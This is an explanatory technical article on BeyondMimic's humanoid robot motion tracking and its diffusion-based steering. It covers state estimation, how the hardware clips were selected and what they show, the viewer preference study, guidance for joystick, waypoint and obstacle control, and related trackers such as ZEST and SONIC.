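For the August preprint, Liao and colleagues ran 29 clips on a physical G1, including the balances and the goal celebration. They report 30 in the revised version. According to Frontier's entry on the paper, they trained with the manufacturer's parameters for the robot and did no system identification, so they had not fitted the simulator to the particular robot that performed the clips.

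### Commands in less than a millisecond

The policy sends new joint setpoints every 20 milliseconds. Computing them takes less than 1 millisecond on the G1's own processor, so tracking needs neither a graphics card nor an outside computer. Liao and colleagues run each trained network with ONNX Runtime, a program for executing neural networks stored in a standard file format. The control software around it is in C++, a language that gives programmers close control over timing. (The diffusion model is slower and ran on a separate computer.)

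Delay matters because the robot keeps moving while the software works. In a jump at nearly two turns per second, the body turns another 7 degrees in 10 milliseconds, so a command based on measurements that old is calculated for a position the robot has already left. The August randomization included no lag between measurement and command, so slow software would have added an error that the policy had never been trained on.

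The team has released this software as HybridRobotics' *motion tracking controller*, which uses ROS 2, a common framework for passing messages between robot programs. It can also run a policy in the MuJoCo simulator, so users can find a mistake such as a wrong joint order before it damages a robot.

### Estimating speed without outside cameras

Without motion-capture cameras, the robot has to estimate its own position and speed. Joint sensors measure how its limbs are bent. An inertial measurement unit in the body contains a gyroscope, which measures rotation, and an accelerometer. The gyroscope and accelerometer together determine the body's tilt quite reliably, because gravity always points down.

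Nothing comparable fixes the robot's place in the room. The software could add up the measured accelerations to get the speed, and add up the speeds to get the position, but then small errors add up too. If the estimated tilt is wrong by 1 degree, some of gravity looks like a horizontal acceleration:

$$9.81 \times \sin 1^\circ \approx 0.17 \text{ m/s}^2$$

After three seconds, the speed estimate is off by 0.5 m/s and the position by 0.77 m.

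A foot that stands still on the floor stops this drift. The foot's velocity in the room is the sum of the pelvis's velocity, a part due to the pelvis's rotation, and a part due to the moving joints. Setting the sum to zero gives the velocity of the pelvis:

$$v = -\,\omega \times r(q) - J(q)\,\dot q$$

Here $\omega$ is the pelvis's rotational velocity and $r(q)$ is the foot's position relative to the pelvis at joint angles $q$. The last term, $J(q)\,\dot q$, is how fast the joints move the foot relative to the pelvis. If the leg moves the foot backwards at 1 m/s and the foot doesn't slide, the pelvis must be moving forwards at 1 m/s.

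A Kalman filter combines the two sources. It predicts the new speed from the accelerometer, then shifts the prediction part of the way towards the speed calculated from the leg. For a single number, the correction is

$$\hat v = v_{\text{pred}} + K\,(v_{\text{leg}} - v_{\text{pred}})$$

The gain $K$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the leg measurement is expected to be more reliable. With $K = 0.2$, a prediction of 1.10 m/s and a leg measurement of 1.00 m/s give an estimate of 1.08 m/s. The full filter corrects position and tilt in the same way.

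The filter also needs data on which foot is on the floor. Liao and colleagues pair it with a generalized momentum observer, presumably to supply this. Such an observer compares the robot's actual momentum with the momentum gravity and the motors should have produced, and attributes the difference to outside forces. A 35 kg robot in free fall gains 343 kg·m/s of downward momentum every second. If it gains none, something must be pushing it up with 343 newtons. The same comparison for each joint shows which leg carries the load. The estimator runs 500 times a second, or ten times for each command from the policy.

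### Getting up from the floor

A robot that gets up from lying on its back may roll over, push with its forearms, kneel and then bring its feet underneath it. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, by He, Dong and colleagues, contrasts getting up with walking because the contact patterns are much more complex. Almost any part of the body may touch the floor during a get-up, whereas in walking the soles touch it one after the other.

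This breaks the BeyondMimic estimator's assumption that only the end effectors are in contact. When the robot kneels, its weight is on its knees and its feet may drag. If a foot slides backwards at 0.3 m/s while the filter treats it as fixed, the filter overestimates the pelvis's forward velocity by 0.3 m/s. If the filter uses no contacts at all, it has only the accelerometer to rely on, and its estimate drifts.

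A wrong speed estimate is dangerous once the robot is nearly upright. Suppose the estimate is 0.5 m/s forwards while the robot is standing still. According to the formula for balancing on one leg, the robot would need to centre its pressure on the floor 13 cm ahead of its centre of mass to stop a movement of that speed. Since it isn't moving, this response pushes it over backwards. A wrong position estimate does less harm at first, but the policy may make the robot step or lunge towards a place where it already is.

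Liao and colleagues report occasional failures of this kind, and their example for the trackers is getting up. They ran four get-up passages on the robot, taken from two recordings and totaling 73 seconds, but don't say how many attempts failed. They used two remedies for motions with this much ground contact.

The first was to correct the position with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances to the surroundings. Software can match each scan with earlier ones to work out how far the scanner has moved, whichever part of the robot is on the floor. The method needs recognizable surfaces, such as walls, and a robot lying on the floor may block much of the scanner's view. Many scanners also complete only about ten scans a second, one for every five commands from the policy. The estimate still depends on the inertial sensors between scans, and a quick roll can distort a scan.

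Other projects try to improve this combination. *LIKO* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines LiDAR, inertial and leg measurements in one filter on a two-legged robot. *HR2-KILO* (2025), tested on several humanoids, reports very frequent estimates and less drift than earlier LiDAR methods. Neither result solves the get-up problem, because leg measurements help only when the software knows which part of the body is not moving.

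The second remedy was to leave out the inputs that depend on the estimate, which are the position error and the linear velocity. Errors in the estimate then can't affect the policy, but the policy also loses these inputs when they are accurate. Without the position error, the robot can't detect or correct drift, so it may finish in the wrong place. This matters little when the robot is getting up, because it stays in roughly the same spot.

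The missing velocity could matter more in a jump. Two robots in the air may have identical poses, joint speeds and rotations while one travels forwards at 0.5 m/s and the other at 1 m/s. By the balance formula, the faster one must step 13 cm further ahead to stop, but a policy that receives only the current moment gets the same inputs from both. It may do well if every jump in its recording has about the same speed, but a push before take-off would be hard to correct. Whether to include velocity must also be decided before training, because the robot has to supply the same inputs the network learned with.

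Liao and colleagues leave a better estimator to future work. One approach is to use a small neural network to estimate how firmly each of many points across the body rests on the floor. The estimator could then treat a knee as a fixed point while the robot kneels on it, and stop doing so when the knee slides.

### From 25 recordings to 29 clips

Before using the robot, Liao and colleagues ran the policies for 25 long LAFAN1 references in MuJoCo, and all of them completed their references. MuJoCo computes contacts differently from the training simulator, so the test exposes policies that rely on the training simulator's peculiarities. It can't expose errors common to both simulators, such as a wrong mass in the robot model. It would also miss an estimator error if the simulated robot used its exact speed, and Liao and colleagues don't say in the August text whether it did.

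The robot didn't perform most of these references in full, because the test area was too small. The team instead chose 29 clips, which the paper calls challenging, dynamic and rich in contacts. Four are the short clips from earlier projects. The other 25 are passages from 14 of the long references:

| Kind of motion | Passages on the robot | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 8 | 184 s |
| Dancing | 5 | 258 s, plus one whole dance and the end of another |
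| Falling and getting up | 4 | 73 s |
| Running | 3 | 98 s |
| Jumping | 3 | 49 s |
| Fighting and sports | 2 | 9 s, plus the end of a recording |

The passages with stated start and end times add up to about 11 minutes. Including the whole dance and the two passages that run to the end of a recording, the robot performed for roughly 15 minutes, compared with about 75 minutes in simulation. Half of the timed passages lasted 20 seconds or less. Two lasted about two minutes, including the first 118 seconds of dance1_subject1, the dance with the cartwheel. The paper doesn't say when the cartwheel occurs, so it's unclear whether the robot performed it.

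Choosing hard passages makes the trial more demanding in one way, because a policy that can hop on one leg and do two cartwheels is unlikely to fail on an ordinary walk between them. But it also avoids problems that arise only in a full performance. A robot that drifts slowly off course for three minutes may reach a wall, while a 20-second passage ends long before that. The motors also have less time to heat up, and heat was a serious problem when the ASAP team recorded jumps and kicks. Someone who picks the passages can also make them start and end at convenient moments.

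When a passage begins, the robot should already be in the recorded pose and moving at the recorded speed, but a real robot starts from a standstill. In Frontier's entry, Liao and colleagues list several failure modes, including a tendency to stumble at the start and end of motions. The entry doesn't say whether this happens with the trackers or the diffusion model, but the mismatch at the start could plausibly cause it in the trackers.

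Because the team chose the clips deliberately, we also can't tell from them how often the robot would succeed on passages nobody tried. To estimate that rate, the team could have divided the recordings into passages that fit the room and tested a random sample. The 29 clips establish that one training setup produced policies for many kinds of movement on real hardware, which is a strong result for a shared configuration, but not that 25 three-minute performances would work on the robot as they did in MuJoCo.

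### One good performance, or nine out of ten?

The August paper gives no success rates for the robot. The closest it comes is five consecutive performances of the celebration and the side kick. Liao and colleagues say the 360-degree jump works "fluidly and reliably" but give no count.

The same list of 29 completed clips would be much stronger evidence of reliability if the robot had tried each clip only once than if it had tried each several times. With one attempt per clip, a robot with an average success rate below 90% would have less than about a 5% chance of completing all 29. If the team could instead try each clip up to five times and keep the best attempt, a robot that falls in half of its attempts would have about a 97% chance of completing any one clip and about a 40% chance of completing all 29.

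Later projects ran BeyondMimic policies hundreds of times in simulation, which fills part of the gap. But these simulations don't include estimator drift, the known cause of failures on the real robot, unless someone adds it.

Liao and colleagues roughly doubled the training data in the revision but report only one more clip on the robot. Frontier's entry warns that they ran only a subset of the training motion on hardware. 商傳媒 calls the 30 motions representative and says that the robot performed them successfully. "Representative" fits the variety of the motions but doesn't indicate how often each one worked.

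### Two cartwheels, a sprint and a moonwalk

For the agile motions, finishing is a fairly good test of tracking, because a robot can't complete a cartwheel by doing something much easier, and it falls if it gets the timing wrong. Liao and colleagues knew of no earlier research showing the double cartwheel, sprints, hops or spinning jumps on a humanoid, except possibly on Boston Dynamics' Atlas.

Doing two cartwheels in a row is harder than doing two separate ones. After a single cartwheel, the robot can take a step to regain its balance. In a sequence, it goes straight from the first landing into the second cartwheel, so any error in its direction or speed carries over. The trial therefore tests whether the policy can start a cartwheel from the robot's own imperfect state as well as from the recorded one.

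An out-and-back sprint mostly tests how well the robot tracks position and heading. Sensing gravity doesn't help correct heading errors, and a robot that runs 10 metres while 5 degrees off course ends up almost 0.9 m to the side. It then has to brake, turn and accelerate again, with its whole body leaning. The three running passages lasted 11, 37 and 50 seconds. The August text gives neither the robot's speed nor the distance, so readers can't compare these sprints with those of other robots.

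A second group of motions depends on style: the Charleston (a quick 1920s dance), the moonwalk, an old person's walk, badminton and tennis movements, and a walk that turns into a crawl. In the moonwalk, one foot carries the weight while the other glides backwards over the floor, so an estimator that treated the gliding foot as fixed would get the robot's speed wrong. Going from a walk to a crawl shifts the weight from the feet to the hands and knees, which makes estimation difficult in the same way as getting up does.

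For these motions, finishing is much weaker evidence that the robot tracked the performer well. A robot could stay on its feet through the whole Charleston while taking smaller steps and swinging its arms less vigorously than the performer. The reward would barely fall, since the position score is still above 0.97 when every body part is 5 cm from its target. Fu and colleagues saw a more extreme case in simulation, where a BeyondMimic policy completed a breakdance but left out most of a turn.

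Liao and colleagues write that the robot's motions are "instantly recognizable to casual observers", but in August they had not tested this in a study with observers or reported how far the real robot's limbs were from the reference. The videos are good evidence that someone who knows the Charleston will recognize it. That doesn't show the robot dances it well, since people can identify a dance from a rather poor imitation.

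### What 77 viewers preferred

The revision adds a study in which, according to Frontier's entry, 77 people compared BeyondMimic's walking and running with those of Unitree's built-in controller for the G1. They judged BeyondMimic's motion more human-like and natural in 70.8% of the comparisons.

It makes sense to ask people here. A tracker's error is easy to compute when there is a reference, for instance as the mean distance between the robot's joints and their targets over $T$ frames and $J$ joints:

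$$\text{MPJPE} = \frac{1}{TJ}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\| p_{t,j} - \hat p_{t,j} \|$$

Mean per-joint position error (MPJPE) cannot be calculated for Unitree's controller, because it follows a speed command and has no recorded human motion to match. Even with a reference, the error only measures how closely the robot copied one person's walk, and many other walks look just as human.

The 70.8% can't come from one answer from each of the 77 viewers, because 54 of 77 is 70.1% and 55 of 77 is 71.4%. Unless some answers are missing, at least some viewers must have made several comparisons. Answers from the same person are not independent, but even if each viewer counted only once, the sampling error would be about 10 percentage points either way. The preference is therefore clearly above the 50% expected from guessing, at least for the clips they watched.

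It is uncertain how far the preference extends beyond those clips. Frontier's entry and 商傳媒 both give only the overall figure from Liao and colleagues, without separate figures for walking and running. The average could hide a large difference. If half of the comparisons were about walking and half about running, preferences of 55% and 87% would also average 71%. Neither account gives the number of clips, who the viewers were, or whether the two motions appeared side by side and in random order.

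商傳媒 also leaves out that the comparison covered only walking and running, which makes the result sound as if it applied to everything the robot learned, including cartwheels and dances. The built-in controller is also a rather easy baseline to beat, because a manufacturer needs it to keep customers' robots upright on many floors and has less reason to make the walk look human. A learned walk from another motion tracker would have been a harder comparison. It is perhaps more surprising that Unitree's controller won 29.2% of the comparisons than that it didn't win the other 70.8%.

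*ViT-H* (2026), which turns videos of people into motions for the G1, describes a viewer study in more detail. All 20 participants had a background in computer vision or robotics research, and 12 had worked with humanoids. In each trial, they watched the original video of a person above two robot motions, shown side by side in random order, and chose the one that better transferred the person's motion to the robot. Experts may notice errors that other people miss, but they may also judge differently from the general public, whom the robot is meant to convince.

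Participants in the two studies also answered different questions. Those in *ViT-H* could see the original and judged faithfulness to that one performance, while BeyondMimic's viewers judged which motion was more human-like. A robot that straightened up an old person's stooped walk might win on human-likeness but should lose on faithfulness.

A preference between two robots also doesn't show how human either of them looks, since both could look mechanical. In the Motion Turing Test, proposed in 2026, evaluators rate each motion separately for how much it resembles human motion. They see only a sequence of body poses, so metal limbs or a visible battery can't reveal which motions come from a robot. Appearance is less of a problem in BeyondMimic's study, where the same model of robot performs both motions, but differences in appearance would make a direct comparison with people meaningless.

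The test covers 15 kinds of action, performed by humanoid robots and by ten volunteers with different movement habits. The human clips provide a standard that is missing when only two controllers are compared. If BeyondMimic's run scored halfway between Unitree's and a person's, that would tell us more than knowing which of the two robots viewers preferred.

The volunteers also imitated robots, to create difficult cases for the evaluators. These clips show people moving stiffly and mechanically, so a low score for human-likeness doesn't necessarily mean that a machine made the motion. The scores are also hard to interpret for some of the motions BeyondMimic copied, such as the moonwalk. A good moonwalk is supposed to look like gliding, so a faithful copy might score lower than a sloppy one. For dances like that, having evaluators choose between two robots with the original performance in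 view is the better test.

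## Joystick steering and obstacle avoidance: one model distilled from many trackers

A tracker can only replay its recording. If someone puts a chair in the robot's way during the three-minute dance, the robot will hit it, because the policy's inputs describe only the recorded motion and the robot's own body. An operator also can't make the robot turn left halfway through. Liao and colleagues therefore use the trackers to train a second network that lets people steer the robot.

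Liao and colleagues see two problems with a more obvious solution, in which a planner would generate new reference poses that lead around the chair and a tracker trained on enough different motions could follow them. The planner doesn't compute forces, so it may generate motions that the tracker cannot perform. It is also hard to decide how often to plan again, because a robot that rarely replans reacts too late, while one that replans constantly may keep switching between going left and going right.

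A single network that outputs joint commands directly needs no planner, but it is hard to steer. Goals concern the robot's position and speed, but the network outputs joint setpoints. The 29 setpoints alone don't determine whether the robot will be walking at 0.5 or 1 m/s a moment later, because that also depends on its pose and which foot carries the weight. A new kind of goal therefore usually requires retraining the network.

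*Diffuse-CLoC* (Huang, Truong and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by training one diffusion model to predict states and actions together. The goal then applies to the predicted states, and the actions follow from them. The method was used only on simulated characters. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organization that took part in the work, reports that it succeeded in 71% of obstacle-jumping trials, compared with 22% for a planner combined with a tracker. Huang and Truong also co-led BeyondMimic, which applies the method to a real robot.

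### From simulated runs to training data

For the August version, Liao and colleagues trained trackers to follow walking motions from LAFAN1 and from AMASS, a large collection of motion capture data. They then ran the trackers in simulation and recorded the robot's states and the trackers' actions. The diffusion model learns from these records. This process, called distillation, uses no reward and no further trial and error.

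The original motion capture data could not replace these runs because it contains no joint setpoints and few mistakes. Domain randomization makes the simulated robot slip or lean a little, so the data from these runs includes the commands the trackers used to recover.

The diffusion model takes longer than a tracker to compute its commands, so Liao and colleagues added random delays to the actions when they trained the trackers. The recorded commands therefore already suit a robot that reacts slightly late.

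Each training example is a short stretch of a run:

$$\tau_t = [\,a_t,\; s_{t+1},\; a_{t+1},\; \dots,\; s_{t+H},\; a_{t+H}\,]$$

Here $s$ is a state, $a$ is an action and $H$ is the number of steps ahead, which was 16 in August. If the model runs at the trackers' 50 steps a second, it predicts 0.32 seconds of motion. Training counts errors only in the first eight actions, presumably because the robot makes a new prediction long before it would use the later actions.

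The model also receives the current state and the states and actions from the previous four time steps. It gets no reference motion, so only this brief history indicates which foot should move next.

### Removing noise step by step

During training, a program adds random noise to each stretch, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that hardly anything of the motion is left. The network learns to recover the original by minimizing the squared error

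$$\mathcal{L} = \big\| x_\theta(\tau_t^k,\, O_t,\, k) - \tau_t \big\|^2$$

where $\tau_t^k$ is the stretch with noise level $k$, $O_t$ is the history, and $x_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the clean stretch. States and actions can have different noise levels. To generate a new motion, the software starts with pure noise, asks the network for an estimate, removes part of the noise and repeats this 20 times.

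Denoising in many steps lets the model produce one of several possible motions instead of their average. If people in the data turn left about as often as right after a certain footstep, a network that predicted the motion in one step would minimize its squared error by predicting the average, walking straight ahead. With many steps, the random starting noise tips the estimate slightly to one side, and later steps develop it into a proper left or right turn.

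The August network is a transformer with six layers and just under 20 million parameters, which is tiny compared with a language model.

### One push from the joystick

Left to itself, this model produces walking like that in its training data. Guidance steers it while it removes the noise. For joystick control, the person's input is a horizontal velocity $g_v$, and the cost is half the squared difference from the predicted velocity, summed over the predicted steps:

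$$G(\tau) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'} \| v_{t'} - g_v \|^2$$

Take a single predicted step in which the robot moves forward at 0.5 m/s while the joystick commands 1.0 m/s. The cost of this step is $\tfrac12 (0.5-1.0)^2 = 0.125$. Its gradient, the derivative with respect to the predicted speed, is

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial v} = 0.5 - 1.0 = -0.5$$

The negative sign means a higher speed would lower the cost. Guidance moves the prediction against the gradient, so it raises the speed. With a step size of 0.1, for example, the predicted speed rises from 0.50 to 0.55 m/s and the cost falls to 0.101. If the prediction were already 0.9 m/s, the push would be a fifth as strong. If it were 1.2 m/s, guidance would lower it.

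The cost contains no joint setpoints, so the push by itself changes only the predicted velocity. The prediction is then briefly inconsistent, with the pelvis moving at 0.55 m/s while the legs step as if for 0.5 m/s. The network was trained on stretches in which velocity, legs and setpoints match, so its next denoising step tends to adjust the legs and setpoints to the higher speed. In Diffuse-CLoC, the RAI Institute explains, predicted actions can depend on future states, so a change later in the stretch can affect the command the robot is about to carry out.

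The pushes have a justification in probability. Liao and colleagues treat a motion's chance of meeting the goal as proportional to $\exp(-G)$. By Bayes' theorem, the direction towards motions that are both natural and suited to the goal is then

$$\nabla_\tau \log p(\tau \mid \text{goal}) = \nabla_\tau \log p(\tau) - \nabla_\tau G(\tau)$$

The network supplies $\nabla_\tau \log p(\tau)$, which points towards motions like those in the data.

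The result is a compromise between the two. Suppose that, given the recent history, the model's likely speeds centre on 0.5 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, and that the speed stays constant over 16 predicted steps. With a command of 1.0 m/s, the most probable speed is

$$v = \frac{0.5/0.2^2 + 16 \times 1.0}{1/0.2^2 + 16} \approx 0.70 \text{ m/s}$$

As the robot speeds up, each new prediction starts from a faster walk, so the robot can approach the commanded speed over several predictions. Multiplying the cost by a larger factor would bring the robot to that speed sooner but could push the prediction towards motions the model hasn't learned. If the model was trained only on walking, a command of 5 m/s can't make the robot sprint.

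The formula also has no term for which way the robot faces. When the joystick points left, sidestepping would satisfy the formula as well as turning would. If the robot turns, it does so because people in the data mostly walk in the direction they face.

### A waypoint and a pillar

With a different cost, the same trained model can steer the robot to a waypoint, a chosen point in the room. This cost combines the squared distance to the waypoint, which pulls the robot closer, with the robot's squared speed, which makes it slow down and stop. The weight shifts from distance to speed as the robot approaches, with 98% on distance at 2 m and 82% on speed at 10 cm.

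Liao and colleagues treat these weights as fixed when they compute the gradient. Otherwise, guidance could lower the cost of arriving too fast by keeping the robot away from the target, where speed has less weight.

For obstacles, the software builds a signed distance field, a map that gives the distance from any point to the nearest obstacle and is negative inside one. It treats each part of the robot's body as a sphere and calculates each sphere's gap to the nearest obstacle. A penalty rises logarithmically as the gap shrinks. The resulting push away from the obstacle is inversely proportional to the gap, so it is ten times as strong at 10 cm as at 1 m. Below a small threshold, the formula switches to a parabola, because the logarithm would be infinite at contact and undefined inside the obstacle.

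The cost covers every part of the body, so an outstretched hand can trigger a correction even when the torso would clear the pillar. To make the robot walk around a pillar to a waypoint, the software adds the two costs and uses the gradient of the sum. None of this requires new training. Liao and colleagues demonstrated joystick control, waypoint navigation and obstacle avoidance on the real robot with the August model.

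### Body positions or joint angles?

A complete prediction with 20 denoising steps took about 20 milliseconds in August, the same as the interval between two tracker commands. The model ran outside the robot on a laptop graphics chip, an NVIDIA RTX 4060, in a separate thread so that it did not block the rest of the control software.

*NaP-Control* (2026), a later controller for simulated characters, criticizes Diffuse-CLoC and a similar method for using this kind of guidance, because repeatedly computing gradients makes control slow and sometimes unstable. BeyondMimic's 20 milliseconds were evidently fast enough for walking, although a tracker needs less than one millisecond and no graphics chip. A comparison from August makes the criticism about stability harder to dismiss.

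Liao and colleagues trained the model with two descriptions of the robot's state. Both contain the position, velocity and orientation of the robot's root, normally the pelvis. The first adds the positions and velocities of all body parts, and the second adds joint angles and speeds. The robot has 30 body parts and 29 joints, so the first description has 189 numbers per moment and the second has 67.

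The researchers ran each version 50 times on two tests. In one, the simulated robot walked for 15 seconds and received a push every second that changed its velocity by up to 0.5 m/s. In the other, it had to follow joystick commands to go forward, backward, turn left and turn right, for three seconds each. A run failed if the robot lost balance or ignored a command.

| State description | Stayed up under pushes | Followed the joystick |
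|---|---|---|
| Body positions | 100% | 80% |
| Joint angles | 72% | 0% |

With 50 runs each, either difference is very unlikely to be luck. Liao and colleagues attribute both to errors that add up along the limbs. If the predicted hip and knee angles are each off by 2 degrees in the same direction, the foot of a 0.6 m leg is about 3 cm out of place. When the model predicts the foot's position directly, hip and knee errors don't add to the foot's error. In theory, joint angles should be the better description, since they come closer to containing everything needed to predict the next state.

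The 0% is surprising because the joystick cost uses only the root's velocity, which both versions predict, so joint angles did not make the goal harder to express. According to Liao and colleagues, the version with joint angles was probably too fragile to begin with, and guidance pushed it further from the motions it was trained on. It failed quickly and abruptly even after careful tuning. Guidance therefore needs a model that walks robustly without it. Some of the other version's advantage may come from network size, though, because longer state descriptions call for larger networks.

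Even the better version was not reliable. It failed in 20% of 12-second tests without pushes, or roughly once per minute.

### Compressing the actions

The August model had learned only walking, and Liao and colleagues doubted that guidance could move it from one skill to a very different one. They compare skills to curves that cross in places. Guidance can move the robot from one curve to another near a crossing, but if the desired skill is too far away, the robot continues its current skill. This is because a gradient only gives the small change that would lower the cost, and there may be no series of such changes that turns a walk into a cartwheel.

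The November revision changes the design. In the abstract, Liao and colleagues call it a unified latent diffusion model. "Latent" means that the model works with compressed codes, and 商傳媒 reports that a variational autoencoder compresses the robot's action commands before the diffusion model generates motion. Such an autoencoder consists of an encoder that turns its input into a short code $z$ and a decoder that turns the code back. In its usual form, applied to an action $a$, training minimizes

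$$\| a - D(z) \|^2 + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid a)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

where $D$ is the decoder and $q(z \mid a)$ is the range of codes that the encoder assigns to the action. The KL term measures how far this range is from a standard normal distribution, and $\beta$ sets how much that matters. It keeps the codes close together and makes neighbouring codes stand for similar actions.

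In Frontier's entry on the revised paper, Liao and colleagues report that the latent model succeeded at a simulated cartwheel 95% of the time, compared with 5% for a version without the encoding. The 5% is not a result for the August model, which had never learned a cartwheel. The entry doesn't give the number of trials, but luck could explain such a large gap only if there were very few.

A plausible reason is that errors in raw actions affect each joint separately. With BeyondMimic's action scale, an error of 0.4 in one action changes that joint's torque by a tenth of its maximum, or 14 N·m at the knee. The robot may be able to recover from this while walking, but it has little time to do so during a cartwheel. A small error in a code instead slightly changes the commands for all the joints, which the decoder has learned to keep coordinated.

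According to 网易, the new model lets the robot change from walking to running when the commanded speed rises, and go from a joystick-controlled walk into a roll, a spin kick or a flip kick and back again. The goals a person supplies determine when the robot does a flip, so the portal's headline, which credits the team with working out that timing, is a little misleading.

The revision also adds motion inpainting, in which a person specifies a few future poses and the model fills in the movement between them. A target pose works much like a target speed, with a penalty that grows with the distance between the predicted pose and the desired one.

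Liao and colleagues say in their abstract that inpainting, joystick control and obstacle avoidance all worked on the real robot without further training. Frontier's entry reports the same and adds that the real robot switched from walking to running, but the speed errors it lists, 12.14% for walking and 13.65% for running, come from simulation. If these are percentages of the commanded speed, a robot told to run at 3 m/s would be off by about 0.4 m/s. That is accurate enough for a person with a joystick, who can correct the speed by pushing the stick further.

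### Where steering breaks down

In August, an external motion-capture system, not the robot, located the obstacles and waypoints. It also improved the estimate of the robot's own state. The revised version still relied on motion capture for its waypoint and obstacle demonstrations, according to Frontier's entry. The demonstrations therefore show that the model can steer around a pillar when given its position. In an unfamiliar room, the robot would also have to locate the obstacles itself. Joystick control needs no map, but it needs a good estimate of the robot's velocity, and Liao and colleagues warn that estimation errors carry over into the generated motion.

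The revised model predicts 0.64 seconds ahead, which BeyondMimic describes as too short for long-term planning. At 1 m/s, the robot covers 64 cm in that time. It can step around a pillar, but if a wide wall stands between it and the waypoint, the guidance toward the waypoint and away from the wall may cancel out and leave the robot standing there. To get around the wall, the robot would first have to move away from the waypoint, and the benefit would come long after the period the model predicts. A separate program could supply intermediate waypoints.

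A cartwheel lasts about three times as long as the period the model predicts, so the model can't plan the landing when the robot starts to tip over. It has to rely on each part of the movement making the next one likely. The same dependence on recent motion might explain why the model sometimes gets stuck repeating a pattern. Once the last few steps all belong to one movement, the model is most likely to continue it, and guidance may be too weak to make it switch.

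Besides the stumbles at the start and end of motions, the team reports that guidance works better for coarse goals than for precise ones. Many different movements would keep the robot walking at roughly the right speed for half a second, but very few would place a hand within a centimetre of a target, and perhaps none of those are close to the training data.

The model's behavior is more encouraging in situations it cannot handle at all. Liao and colleagues noticed in August that the robot mostly stayed still when it had fallen or was caught on the gantry (the frame used to support it), so people could safely set it upright again. They contrast this with reinforcement learning policies, which often make a robot thrash about in such situations.

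BeyondMimic doesn't explain the stillness or report how often it occurred. It may come from training on squared error. When an unfamiliar state doesn't clearly match any one motion, a network trained this way tends to output an average of many commands, and averaging left and right steps leaves the legs almost still. The stillness was observed in the model trained only on walking. Going still is useful for a robot on the floor, but a robot that went still halfway through a flip kick would fall.

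## Later trackers: other robots, and one policy for thousands of motions

In August 2025, each BeyondMimic tracker ran on one robot model, the G1, and followed one recording. Later projects applied similar training to other robots or trained a single policy to track thousands of motions. Several started from BeyondMimic's reward and motor settings, and some used BeyondMimic as a baseline.

### ZEST: one recipe for Atlas, the G1 and Spot

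The RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics presented *ZEST* in February 2026. They trained policies for the G1, the four-legged robot Spot, and Boston Dynamics' Atlas, a 1.8-metre humanoid weighing about 100 kg. Each robot uses one set of training settings for all its motions. The reference motions come from motion capture, phone videos and hand-made animation. The team can film a movement in the morning, train a policy during the day and run it on the robot that evening.

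Much of the training resembles BeyondMimic's. A sampler uses the policy's failures to choose the moments in a motion where training attempts start, and each joint's stiffness follows from its motor's inertia. Each policy used on the real robots learned a single skill and took about ten hours to train on one NVIDIA L4, a fairly small data-centre GPU.

ZEST needs no state estimator, because its policy never receives the robot's position or linear velocity. BeyondMimic leaves these out only when it can't estimate them reliably. ZEST's policy gets the joint angles and speeds, the torso's rotational speed, the direction of gravity, its own last action and the next moment of the reference motion. ZEST hypothesizes that the policy can infer contacts and speed on ordinary ground from its last action and the other inputs. Atlas's forward roll, army crawl and breakdance support this, since they involve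 the kind of floor contact that misleads BeyondMimic's estimator.

The drawback is that the robot can't tell where it is. The G1 climbed a 0.75 m box without measuring the box's position, which worked as long as it started in about the right place. It climbed up five times in a row and down five times in a row from nearly the same start. All trials also succeeded when the team varied the start by up to 10 cm and 0.3 rad (17 degrees), the range used in training, but some failed beyond that.

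ZEST adds the policy's output to the reference angle $\hat q$ of each joint, whereas BeyondMimic adds it to a fixed nominal angle:

$$q^* = \hat q + \Sigma a$$

Here $\Sigma$ holds a scale for each joint. When the policy outputs zero, the joints already move roughly as in the recording, so an untrained policy has a better start. The team tested this by training one Atlas policy on 15 motions in simulation and changing one component at a time. Replacing the recorded angle with a fixed nominal one hurt performance most. BeyondMimic still works with a fixed angle, perhaps because its soft joints produce less torque in response to a poor setpoint.

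ZEST sets its gains for a damping ratio of 1, while BeyondMimic uses 2. The inertia is harder to calculate where a motor drives a joint through a linkage, as in many humanoid knees and ankles, because the motor's leverage and the inertia it adds change as the joint bends. ZEST calculates the inertia once, for a typical pose, because updating it at every step slows the simulation by about 20%.

Like Fu and colleagues' method, ZEST gives the robot temporary help early in training, mainly for motions such as handstands and backflips. Without this help, the 15-motion policy needed about 20 hours of training to do as well as the full version did in 10.

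The team also compared a multi-motion Atlas policy with Boston Dynamics' older method, model predictive control, which repeatedly plans the next moments of movement using a physics model. In simulation, model predictive control tracked walking slightly better, but its joint-angle error on the cartwheel was 0.24 rad, compared with 0.09 rad for the policy, and it failed on three of the six motions. One reason is that it needs to be given the timing of each hand and foot contact with the floor in advance.

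ZEST still trains new policies for every robot. *MimicAll* (2026) studies whether one policy can control different bodies, with a benchmark of 464 simulated humanoids from 16 families that appear in training and five that don't.

### SONIC: 611 hours of motion in one policy

In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained one policy on 611 hours of motion capture, about 250 times as much as LAFAN1. They started with about 700 hours and removed movements the robot could not perform in an empty room, such as climbing stairs and sitting down, which left 317,189 clips. Training took seven days on 128 GPUs, or roughly 21,000 GPU-hours.

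SONIC adapts BeyondMimic's training environment. Its reward keeps all six tracking terms, with the same weights and values of $\sigma$, and adds a much stricter term for the head, wrists and ankles, with a $\sigma$ of 0.1 m and a weight of 2. An error of 10 cm scores 0.89 in BeyondMimic's position term but 0.37 in the new one, so SONIC's reward gives the policy a stronger incentive to place the hands and feet precisely.

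To follow so many clips, SONIC's policy receives ten frames of the reference motion, spread over about a second, and the last ten measurements from the robot. An encoder network compresses the reference frames into a short code and rounds each value in the code to one of 32 levels. A second network takes this code and the robot's measurements and outputs the joint setpoints.

One encoder takes robot motions, one takes human poses, and one takes the head and hands combined with a robot motion for the legs. Training pushes the three encoders to produce similar codes for the same movement, so the robot can follow a person's pose without a separate retargeting step.

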